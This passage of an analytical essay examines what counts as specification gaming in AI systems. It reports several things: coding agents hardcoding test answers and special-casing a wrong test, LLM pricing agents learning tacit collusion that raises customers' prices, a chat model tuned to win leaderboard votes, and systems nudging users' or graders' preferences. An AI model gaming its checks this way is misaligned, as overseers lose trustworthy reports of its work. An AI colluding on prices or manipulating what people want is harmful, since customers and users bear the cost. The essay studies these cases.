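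Designers can also reject good work without looking at it, by writing a faulty test. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and gave coding agents a folder in which they could read and edit most of the tests. The researchers call nine of the problems ambiguous. The tests for these problems either accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

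One ambiguous problem gives a number N and asks for two positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1, any A works with M = 1, because every whole number is a multiple of 1. But the test accepts only A = 20250126, so a program that correctly answers A = 2 and M = 1 fails.

Agents responded to such tests by hardcoding, or writing the expected answers into the program or reading them from the test file. Codex, running GPT-5, did this on 44 percent of the ambiguous problems, Claude Code on 33 percent and Gemini CLI on 22 percent. On the other 145 problems, the rates were 0.7, 2.1 and 0 percent, respectively. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only nine ambiguous problems, so 44 percent is four cases, but the gap is large for all three agents.

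Some of this may not have been gaming. Suppose an agent writes a correct general program and adds a line that prints 20250126 when N is 1. The program gives a valid answer to every input, including 1. The person who wrote the problem presumably didn't want programs to copy from the tests, but also didn't want the tests to fail correct programs.

Gabor and colleagues count hardcoding as reward hacking, but they make an exception for a program that first calculated the right number and then matched the arbitrary number of decimal places the test required. They also grant that an agent that "fixed" a faulty test to accept every correct answer could reasonably count as benign or even helpful.

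Gabor and colleagues were stricter in a case where the expected answer was wrong. The problem required positive integers, but one test expected the answer 3 and 0. GPT-5 added special code to produce that answer. They called this reward hacking because the model had put passing the tests ahead of writing a correct program. Someone who treats the tests as the designers' verdict would approve this program and reject one that follows the instructions. The designers' written problem statement is better evidence of what they wanted than their test, and an auditor can see this only by comparing the two.

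### Did the fooled designers really approve?

A defender of the approval test can reply that people approve of a behaviour as they understand it. The raters approved of a claw holding an object, but the claw wasn't holding one. Sakana's researchers approved of kernels that did the whole calculation quickly. On this view, neither group approved of what happened, so their verdicts don't count. The behaviours are gaming because the designers would reject them if they knew the facts.

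The same reply covers wrongful rejection. A Go player who suspected that AlphaGo's move was an operator's slip was rejecting a slip that hadn't happened. Whoever wrote the test that demanded 20250126 would presumably accept other answers once told they were valid.

This is a good reply to errors of fact, because it allows that designers can be mistaken, which the simple definition ruled out. In the invented count, the designers can again be wrong to have approved five solutions, since they would have rejected them with better information. But the reply replaces the designers' actual approval with the approval they would give if they were informed, and somebody else has to find out what they didn't know. In Sakana's case, the decisive evidence came from an outsider who tested the kernels, and only then could anyone tell which of the company's approvals to set aside.

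The reply does not address errors of aim. Imagine a version of the GPT-4o case in which the team had read thousands of flattering answers, knew that flattery had raised the ratings and led some users into bad decisions, and approved the update anyway because it wanted high ratings. The team would have no false belief to correct, so more information would not change its verdict, and under the approval test the flattery would not be gaming.

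A defender might accept that result and argue that the model did what its makers wanted, so people should blame the makers for a bad goal and keep the term "specification gaming" for systems that defeat the goal they were given. This divides the blame reasonably when designers have one clear aim, as when a company asks for flattery and gets it.

But designers usually have more than one aim, and the narrower aims are supposed to serve the broader ones. Suppose the imaginary team had written, before training, that it would use ratings to measure how much the model helped people. Flattery defeats that purpose, but the team later approves of it because it has come to want high ratings for their own sake. The flattery is gaming by the team's earlier intention and a success by its later verdict. Although the team knows all the facts, that doesn't settle which of the two should count.

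An error of aim can also lead designers to wrongly reject a solution. Suppose a Go expert knew that Move 37 would win but rejected it because it broke with tradition. The expert would understand the move but, if the purpose was to win, would be judging it by the wrong aim.

In the actual GPT-4o case, it isn't clear which kind of error OpenAI made, because either would have led to the same release. Perhaps the company wanted a helpful model and wrongly took users' approval as evidence that the model was helping them, which would be an error of fact. Or perhaps it gave users' approval too much weight as a goal, which would be an error of aim.

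### The same approvals, different goals

This difficulty is general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knows everything a person does can work out what the person wants. They describe the person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents the person's goal. The planner p is whatever turns the goal into conduct, including the person's biases and mistakes. The resulting conduct, written π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair fits the person if

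p(R) = π.

Their first result is that for any conduct π and any goal R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces π whatever goal it is given. Conduct alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Take an invented record of three verdicts on the claw. In the first clip the claw holds the object, and the raters approve. In the second it hovers in front of the object and only seems to hold it, and they approve again. In the third it plainly misses, and they reject it. At least six accounts of the raters fit this record, and they disagree about how many of the verdicts were mistakes:

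| What the raters want | How they reach their verdicts | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| To approve clips where the claw holds the object | They judge sensibly but misread the depth in the second clip | 1 |
| To approve clips where the claw seems to hold the object | They judge without error | 0 |
| Nothing | They give these three verdicts regardless of any goal | 0 |
| To give exactly these three verdicts | They always choose what they want most | 0 |
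| To give the opposite three verdicts | They always choose what they want least | 3 |
| To approve clips where the claw does not hold the object | They misread the depth in the second clip and always choose the verdict that seems worst | 2 |

The last account reverses both the goal and the planner of the first. In the second clip, the raters' two faults cancel out, so they happen to give the verdict they should want. The same three verdicts contain between zero and three mistakes, depending on the account.

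More clips don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the raters see the second clip again from the side and now reject it. They could have wanted a real grasp and misread the depth the first time, or they could have wanted the claw to look as if it was grasping, which it no longer does from the side. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would act in every possible situation, so even a complete record of the raters' conduct, including what they say about their goals, leaves the ambiguity in place.

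*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post discussing the paper, compares such rival accounts to two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory and get the same practical results. But someone who wants to correct the raters' mistakes has to know which verdicts were mistakes, and the accounts differ on that.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

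The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many hypotheses fit the same data, fails here. Most people would take that approach and dismiss half of the table as absurdly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a pair fits the raters, running its planner on its goal reproduces their verdicts. A program that outputs the verdicts therefore needs to be only slightly longer than one that outputs the simplest fitting pair. A few more lines can turn the verdicts into an empty account, such as "they want nothing and give these verdicts regardless" or "they want to give exactly these verdicts". The empty accounts are therefore always close to the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few extra lines, so a preference for simplicity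 can't reliably separate a sensible goal from its opposite.

The sensible account probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify both what people want and how strongly each bias affects them in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a buyer's biases would have to include such details. They argue that the sensible account needs a longer program but don't prove it, and they call it a conjecture. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account happens to be the shortest program. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't make simplicity a reliable way to find the sensible account either.

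People work out each other's goals every day. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody seriously thinks the raters wanted the claw to fail and kept choosing against their own wishes. The theorem therefore allows reasonable beliefs about what designers want, but those beliefs can't come from the record of approvals alone.

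Shared assumptions rule out the perverse accounts much more easily than they settle which of the first two in the table is right. Wanting a real grasp and misreading a picture is ordinary, and so is wanting something that looks good on video. In the claw's case, the researchers clearly wanted a real grasp, since they described the task as grasping and improved the depth cues once they saw the trick. Sincere people can be much harder to interpret. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, admired an aggressive opening used by Meta's program Diplodocus and told Dharna and colleagues that it would probably improve experienced players' average results. Zijlstra still won't play all of it, out of dislike for the risk of throwing away a good game. That could be an irrational fear of losing, or it could be a sensible preference for consistent results over a higher average, in which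 case rejecting the opening is not a mistake.

### Ways to separate error from intention

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding explicit assumptions, but as few as possible. A common one in machine learning is noisy rationality, which holds that people usually choose what serves their goals and that their mistakes are random. This assumption fails for the claw, because the raters repeatedly misread the same camera view in the same way. An algorithm that assumes errors are random would treat this repeated mistake as a preference and infer that the raters like hovering. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a more flexible approach that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts its model of the person's planning to fit systematic errors.

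An auditor judging a particular case can usefully assume that the designers meant what they wrote about the task before they saw any results. This assumption can be wrong, since people write carelessly and change their minds. But the written description is open to inspection, and the auditor can compare the designers' verdicts with it. Under this assumption, a later approval that conflicts with the written purpose may be a mistake and needs an explanation.

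A person's reasoning can also reveal goals that their choices don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, or from Bob's behaviour and called when they were poor.

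Designers often leave a record of how they reached a verdict. Sakana's researchers tested their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs. They would have had little reason to do that if they had wanted only an impressive number, so the tests are evidence that they wanted working kernels and made a factual error. OpenAI's review is less informative because the company consulted both user ratings and expert testers, and the two disagreed.

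This method also requires assumptions. An observer who reads Alice's code has to assume that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. An auditor who reads a company's review notes has to assume that a check labelled "accuracy" was a real attempt to find errors.

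## Checking whether the designers gain from the exploit

Designers' approval may be a poor test when they profit from a result at other people's expense, even if they understand exactly what the system did and wanted that result from the start. Suppose a shop tells a pricing program to maximize its profit. The program learns that price cuts provoke rivals, so it stops making them. The shop's income rises and its customers pay more. The owner reads the logs, understands them and is delighted. The owner has no false belief for an auditor to correct, and the owner's aim hasn't changed, unlike the team's in the imaginary version of the GPT-4o case. Because the owner approves, the approval test doesn't count the program's behavior as specification gaming.

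### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level by watching and matching each other, without agreeing to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error. They simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a Q-learning program, which estimates the long-run profit from each possible price given what both sellers charged last time. The programs chose among 15 prices, at random at first, then increasingly by picking the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told them to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

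The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ is the profit if the sellers priced like a single monopolist. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average gain ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

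The programs mostly kept prices high because it was profitable, so a shop owner would have no reason to object. High prices alone wouldn't show this, because they could also mean that the programs had learned badly, in which case the owner would want them fixed. But the programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When one undercut the other, prices stayed low for a while before both gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers made the next period's profit count only 35 percent as much as the current one's, the threat of punishment lost most of its force and the gain fell from over 0.8 to 0.16.

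These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which made them impractical for a real shop. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds and told each to maximize its user's long-run profit. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts tested. One prompt included an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, and to total profits close to a monopolist's.

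The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices, so the notes about avoiding price wars were at least part of the cause of the high prices. Fish and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that their results also hold with GPT-5.2.

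In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used markets of four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies. Four Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini agents 72 percent and four DeepSeek agents 24 percent. Four GPT agents captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers stop buying.

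Lee's figures also show how monopoly pricing would harm customers. Each unit costs 1.00 to make. Raising the price from the competitive level of 1.33 to the monopoly level of 2.05 increases the share of potential customers who buy nothing from under 2 percent to 24 percent, and the rest pay 0.72 more.

It is less clear how often this would happen outside a simulation. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. In Lee's experiment, however, mixing models from different companies did not reduce collusion by itself. Lee also cites some evidence from a real market, a 2024 study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

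The seller's own choices also affect prices. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' (2026) *How language model agents reshape price competition*, agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a single price every round could keep prices high when they faced each other. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices. Researchers set the task in all these experiments, so no real owner approved of anything, but a real owner could compare the two arrangements and knowingly keep the one that raises prices.

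### Gaming somebody else's test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. US regulators made this public in 2015. The relevant designers were the regulators, who had written the emissions test that Volkswagen gamed. They rejected the result as soon as they understood it, so the case counts as gaming under the approval test. It would not count as gaming if the car's makers were treated as the designers, because the software did exactly what they wanted.

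AI developers are in a similar position when they enter a model in a public ranking. Chatbot Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which they prefer, and ranks the models by the votes. A high rank brings publicity and customers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they chose. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models.

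Testing many versions can raise the highest score through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average.

The site's operators, LMArena, replied that they had invited all developers to submit models for testing, and that a company that submits more versions isn't being unfair to the others. They also said that the published score belongs to the model the company releases, and that versions differ in quality, so the top scorer may simply be the best. This is a fair answer to the worry about luck, as long as enough new votes come in after release.

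It responds less well to another worry, that developers can use private tests to learn what voters like, whether or not those qualities make the answers more useful. In April 2025, Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry turned out to be an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the model the public could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

Suppose such a model wins votes with chatty answers that are no more useful than its rivals'. A developer that trained it to rank highly would approve, but the leaderboard's operators would not, since they presumably want votes to track quality. An auditor can then report that the model gamed the leaderboard but not its training. The operators aren't neutral either, because a leaderboard needs the big developers to take part, but they don't gain from any particular model's inflated score.

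### When a loophole is good news

Researchers can also welcome an exploit for reasons that harm nobody. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of people who test learning algorithms on Atari games and don't mind if a high score comes from a loophole. Likewise, the Lego arm's flip can please algorithm developers but disappoint people who want stacked bricks.

Both groups can see that the arm stacked nothing, and the first group is pleased only because it learned something about the algorithm. The approval test can allow for this if it is based on whether the designers would accept the behaviour as a way of doing the task, not on whether they are glad to have seen it. This change doesn't help with the shop owner, who accepts high prices as an excellent way of doing the task.

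Approval and harm can combine in four ways:

| | Harms others | Harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers approve** | A pricing program keeps prices high for a shop that wants profit | AlphaGo plays Move 37 |
| **Designers reject** | A traffic system nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach | The Lego arm flips the brick instead of stacking it |

(Lee Sedol lost the game in which AlphaGo played Move 37, but he had agreed to play.) The traffic system is a hypothetical example from Krakovna and colleagues. It is rewarded for satisfying its users' preferences, which it can do either by giving useful directions or by changing what users want. Designers who wanted useful directions would reject the second method.

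The approval test depends only on the rows. It counts both the nudging and the flipped brick as gaming, although the nudging manipulates people and the flipped brick only wastes robot time. It clears both Move 37 and the pricing program. People who object to interested approval think that approval shouldn't be enough to clear the pricing program, at least.

### Calling it harmful but not gaming

A defender of the test can accept the result. On this view, gaming is a way of failing the people who set the task, and the pricing program didn't fail them. It harmed customers, but the owner is to blame for that, and it is a separate charge from gaming. A tool isn't defective just because its owner uses it to harm others.

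This answer assigns responsibility sensibly. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech on behalf of the US Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcers, Glad made a similar point about pricing software: "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system."

But someone has to be able to bring the separate charge, and for pricing that is uncertain. The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies only to agreements, and similar prices are not enough to prove one. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit allowed hotel guests to sue several Atlantic City casino-hotels. The guests allege that the hotels fed current, non-public data into the same pricing software and, 90 percent of the time, charged the price it recommended. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), no federal appeals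 court had let such a claim proceed before. The Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about hotels in Las Vegas.

The ruling is narrower than it may sound. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Glad has since stressed that the ruling came at an early stage of a private lawsuit, while a prosecutor would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. It also depends on the hotels having pooled their data, whereas the programs in the experiments had access only to each other's prices.

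A lawyer in the Utah attorney general's office said in March that fully autonomous tacit collusion would be "a tricky one to do anything with" under existing law, as May (2026) reported in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws' reach, Utah enforcer says*. States that write new rules may also face difficulties. In the autumn, a federal court blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

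British regulators have wider powers. The UK's ban also requires an agreement or a concerted practice, but *AI and collusion* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority, notes that the regulator can investigate a whole market and may be able to remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

So in some places, this answer gives customers a name for what happened to them but no remedy. That is mainly a complaint about competition law, and widening the definition of gaming wouldn't lower hotel prices. The answer also creates a smaller problem for people who study AI systems. If they estimate the damage AI systems do by counting incidents of gaming, they will leave out every case in which the owner was pleased.

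### Asking somebody else

Another answer is to have someone other than the designers who gain make the decision. Its defenders then have to say who that should be and why that person should decide.

Asking the users would change nothing for pricing, because the shop is the user. Asking everyone affected creates the opposite problem. In Lee's market, suppose three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50. The fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The rivals would reject the price cut, even though it is ordinary competition and benefits customers. Customers aren't impartial either, and might well reject a price rise that only covered higher costs.

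Regulators have a better claim to decide, since their job is to weigh these interests against each other. But then a program that behaves the same way everywhere might be gaming its task in London and not in Salt Lake City. Its status in the United States could also change whenever one appeals court disagrees with another.

The best reason to ask a particular person is that they wrote the rules the behaviour exploits. That is why emissions regulators were the right judges of Volkswagen's software, and why LMArena is a better judge of a leaderboard entry than the company that submitted it. By the same reasoning, the people to ask about pricing are the legislators who wrote competition law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares badly specified goals for AI to laws with loopholes, which people exploit by keeping to the letter of the law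 and ignoring its spirit. The ban on price-fixing agreements is meant to protect competition, so firms whose programs keep prices high without an agreement could be said to game the ban.

That seems a reasonable use of the word, but it changes the accusation. The law has been gamed, while the shop's own instruction to make money has been carried out in full. It also isn't obvious that the loophole defeats anyone's intention. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that ordinary tacit collusion is lawful because no conceivable rule could ban it without errors. If so, there is a reason for the gap. But Sethi also argues that this reason doesn't extend to algorithms and that existing law already covers them, in which case there is no loophole and the firms are breaking the law.

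### Discounting approval given for the wrong reasons

A third answer is to keep the designers as judges but disregard any approval they give for the wrong reasons. This is the same wrong-kind-of-reason problem as in the demon case, except that here the wrong reason is money. The answer needs a rule for which reasons count, and each obvious candidate has trouble with at least one case.

The simplest rule is to ignore approval that rests on the designer's own gain. This works when a developer excuses an inflated score because the score is good for business. But the shop owner values every price, even an honest one, for the money it brings in. If the rule excludes all of the owner's approvals, the test can no longer distinguish a clever discount from collusion.

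A narrower rule would ignore only gains that weren't part of the stated purpose. If a developer says it enters leaderboards to find out how helpful its models are, its later approval of chatty, unhelpful answers doesn't count if it approves of them for the good publicity they brought. This rule works well for the leaderboard and doesn't change the verdict on the shop, where profit was the stated purpose. But it favours developers who openly declare self-serving aims in advance. If a company announces that it wants the top rank by any means, the rule gives no reason to ignore what it gains from that rank.

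One could also ignore approval that the designers wouldn't give in public. That would rule out the approval of Volkswagen's engineers, who could hardly have defended their software openly. But secrecy is a poor sign of guilt in pricing, because companies that compete honestly have the same reason to keep quiet as those that don't. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice that companies should not publicly disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure itself as a form of collusion.

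An impartial shop owner is a very different judge from the one who set the task, which counts against going further and imagining designers with no personal stake.

In a real case, it probably helps most to ask first who wrote the rules that the behaviour exploited. If the party that gains didn't write them, the designers to ask are the people who did, and the approval test works much as usual. If the party that gains wrote the whole specification, as the shop did, it is clearer to record the harm without calling the behaviour gaming.

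### Who benefits from the word

Designers can have a stake in what a behaviour is called as well as in the behaviour itself. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to mistakes in specifying the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. But "the model gamed the task" makes it sound as if the model misbehaved, so a company embarrassed by its model has a reason to talk about gaming rather than admit that it specified the task badly. A company whose model has set a record has a reason to talk about creativity instead. Interested designers may therefore report too much gaming or too little, depending on whether the result hurt them.

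The word "collusion" causes similar trouble. Calvano and colleagues reserve it for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. Fish and colleagues use it more broadly, for high prices that learning algorithms produce "without human design to produce those outcomes". Bichler and colleagues avoid it because of its legal meaning. For an owner accused of price-fixing, "without human design" is close to a defence. But Glad told an audience of antitrust lawyers that saying "the model did it" leads to a further question. Prices in the GPT-4 experiment depended on a few words in the prompt, so an owner who tried both prompts and kept the one with higher prices has done some designing.

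An auditor can often learn more from what designers did once they understood the behaviour than from what they called it. The researchers who trained the grasping claw added depth cues so that it could no longer fool the raters. A shop that complains its pricing program is greedy but leaves it running has approved of the prices.

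## Judging cases the designers never thought about

Unlike the shop owner in the pricing example, who had a view about high prices, designers often have no view about what their system did because they never imagined it. If asked whether it was gaming, they have to decide on the spot, and their answer may not reflect any wish they already had.

### Gaps in the specification

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would cover every situation that could arise, but people can rarely write one. A buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday hasn't said what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward functions have similar gaps, but these are harder to notice because a reward function still returns a number in situations its designers never considered.

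Some gaps in a specification are oversights, but designers leave others on purpose. Working out every case may take too much effort, or they may plan to revise the reward once they have seen more. An auditor cannot discover what they want in the cases they left open, because the designers have not yet decided.

Sometimes, though, a designer's intentions settle a case the designer never foresaw. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer presumably hadn't considered this behaviour, but wanting the robot to walk was enough to rule it out.

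Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a less straightforward case, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it ignores the vase and knocks it over. This is more a side effect than an exploit, but it raises the same question about unstated wishes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because people read unwritten terms into contracts. They know that a court or an employer would hold them responsible for the breakage, or that they would feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to consult such norms too.

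Norms are enough to judge the case of an ordinary vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add complications. The carrier may be unable to move all the boxes in time without breaking the vase. The boxes may contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, or the vase may be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that in many settings "there is no easy answer" to whether breaking the vase is acceptable, and a designer who wanted the boxes moved may not have an answer either.

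The members of a design team can also want different things. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that ambiguous wording helps legislators agree, since each can support the meaning they prefer. Designers who agree on an instruction may likewise disagree about what it forbids, and may not find out until a system does something that only some of them meant to rule out.

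### Finding criteria by grading

Even one person working alone may not know what they want until they see some results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners, all experienced in building products on language models, write criteria for grading a model's output. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long out of date, but the finding is about the practitioners.

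The model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Its instructions included "Do not extract hashtags as entities." The participants had up to 40 minutes to use a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks. They marked outputs as good or bad and thought aloud as they worked.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they could only work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

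Participants who had seemed to agree on the hashtag rule wanted different things from it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out of the list, while another wanted it listed without the hashtag symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which suited only the second participant because it looked only for the symbol. A third participant, who was also unsure what the rule should mean, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

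The study was small, and most participants graded a task someone else had written, so they had less reason than real designers to have already decided what they wanted. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, but the sessions were too short to test this.

Later studies have found much the same. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, gave scoring tasks such as ranking job applicants to 12 practitioners, who also worked out their criteria gradually as they looked at a model's scores. This study shares several authors with the earlier one, so it isn't independent confirmation. In *iRULER* (2026), people who applied their own grading rubrics to real pieces of writing found flaws in the rubrics and revised them.

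People can change their verdict without changing what they want. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that people judged unchanged models more harshly over time. But when Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same idea twice in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, the scores were only moderately consistent, even though the weight given to each criterion stayed stable.

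### Discovering a verdict or making one

If designers form a view only when they see a behaviour, they aren't discovering whether it was gaming. Suppose an answer in the tweet study listed two proper nouns and one common noun. The participants who relaxed their rule would have rejected it early in the session and accepted it later. Their verdict would have changed because they changed the standard, not because they learned anything new about the answer. Sakana's engineers, by contrast, did learn something new about their kernels.

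Lawyers make a similar distinction between interpretation, which is working out what a contract means, and construction, which is supplying a term the contract lacks. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, describe the line between them as the point where judges are supposed to "stop reading and start deciding". On this view, designers who make up their minds on the spot are deciding, even if they sincerely believe they are reporting what they wanted all along.

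A system also can't comply with a wish that nobody has formed. This matters a lot when developers penalise a language model for gaming or publish how often it cheats, because they are then treating gaming as something the model could have avoided. It matters less if "gaming" only describes a failed specification. The Lego arm had no access to its designers' wishes, and people still call the flip gaming without blaming the arm.

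A verdict reached after the fact can still serve as a rule for future cases. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a training method that adds grading criteria as new errors are discovered. Some of these criteria target gaming, such as a rule against listing too many things. A model can follow that rule once it is part of the grading, but it would be odd to say that earlier answers had broken it.

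Arbel and Hoffman provide some evidence against the objection, because gaps in what designers wanted may be rarer than they look. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent. If people's other choices make a hidden one this predictable, designers may have had a wish about an unforeseen case, and a capable system could have worked it out in advance.

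But the parties had actually agreed on the hidden terms, so they had a shared intention that the models could recover. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the result probably extends to many terms that parties never wrote, at least where they hadn't deliberately left a disagreement open. That is plausible for ordinary terms, which the models predicted almost perfectly. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time. The strange solutions that lead people to argue about gaming may be more like the unusual contracts. Even an accurate prediction of what designers will say when asked doesn't show that they wanted it beforehand.

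### When the system changes what people want

Waiting for people to form a view also gives the system a chance to influence it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges users towards easier destinations. Suppose a user likes a cinema 40 minutes away, but the system keeps recommending one ten minutes away until the user asks for it unprompted. The result satisfies the user's new preference but goes against the old one.

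Designers who wanted useful directions can still reject the nudging. But designers who defined success as whatever users wanted would have to say whether they meant what users wanted before or after the nudging, and they may never have thought about it.

A system can influence its designers' wishes in the same way. In the tweet study, people loosened their criteria to fit what the model tended to produce, though nobody had trained it to cause this. A model rewarded according to their grades could gain by encouraging such changes. Asking the designers afterwards would reward the system for having changed their minds.

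Some wishes that the system influenced should still count, because good directions also change what people want. A user who learns that a road is closed will want another route. Presumably, the warning differs from the nudge toward the nearer cinema because it gives the user a reason to change plans, while the nudge works whether or not that cinema is any better. An auditor could check whether the system still recommends the nearer cinema when doing so earns no extra reward. That would help identify nudging, but it wouldn't settle which of the user's preferences should count.

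### Leaving some cases undecided

The best reply to these difficulties is to allow a third answer besides yes and no. The designers' wishes are incomplete, and there are usually several reasonable ways to complete them. A high-scoring behaviour is gaming if it conflicts with every reasonable completion, not gaming if it conflicts with none, and undecided otherwise. Philosophers called supervaluationists treat vague words in much the same way. They count a man as definitely bald only if he is bald under every acceptable way of making "bald" precise.

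The hashtag instruction makes a good example. Suppose the tweet is "First marathon done #Nike", the model lists Nike without the symbol, and the automatic check passes it. The designers' instruction has at least three possible completions:

1. The model may not list anything that appears only in a hashtag.
2. It may list names from hashtags if it leaves out the symbol.
3. It may list a name from a hashtag only if the tweet is about the thing named.

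Participants in the study held versions of the first two, and the third is invented. The second completion accepts the answer. The other two reject it, because the name appears only in the hashtag and the tweet is about a marathon. So the case is undecided. Two variations give clearer results:

| Tweet and answer | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First marathon done #Nike"; lists Nike | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Undecided |
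| "My Nike shoes fell apart #Nike"; lists Nike | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Not gaming |
| "First marathon done #Nike"; lists #Nike, using a look-alike symbol that the check misses | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Gaming |

The rule answers much of the objection that verdicts are made on the spot. Using the look-alike symbol is gaming however the designers would have completed their wishes, so nobody has to wait for their reaction, and it would still be gaming if they liked the trick. A model that understood the instruction could have avoided it. In the undecided case, the designers can choose a completion and apply it from then on as a new decision.

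The weak point is the word "reasonable". Suppose someone proposes a fourth completion, in which the designers object only to the exact character "#". The look-alike symbol would then be allowed, so the one clear case of gaming would become undecided. If someone else proposes a completion that bans any name appearing in a hashtag, even when the rest of the tweet also mentions it, the shoe complaint becomes undecided too. With enough completions, hardly any case would have a definite answer.

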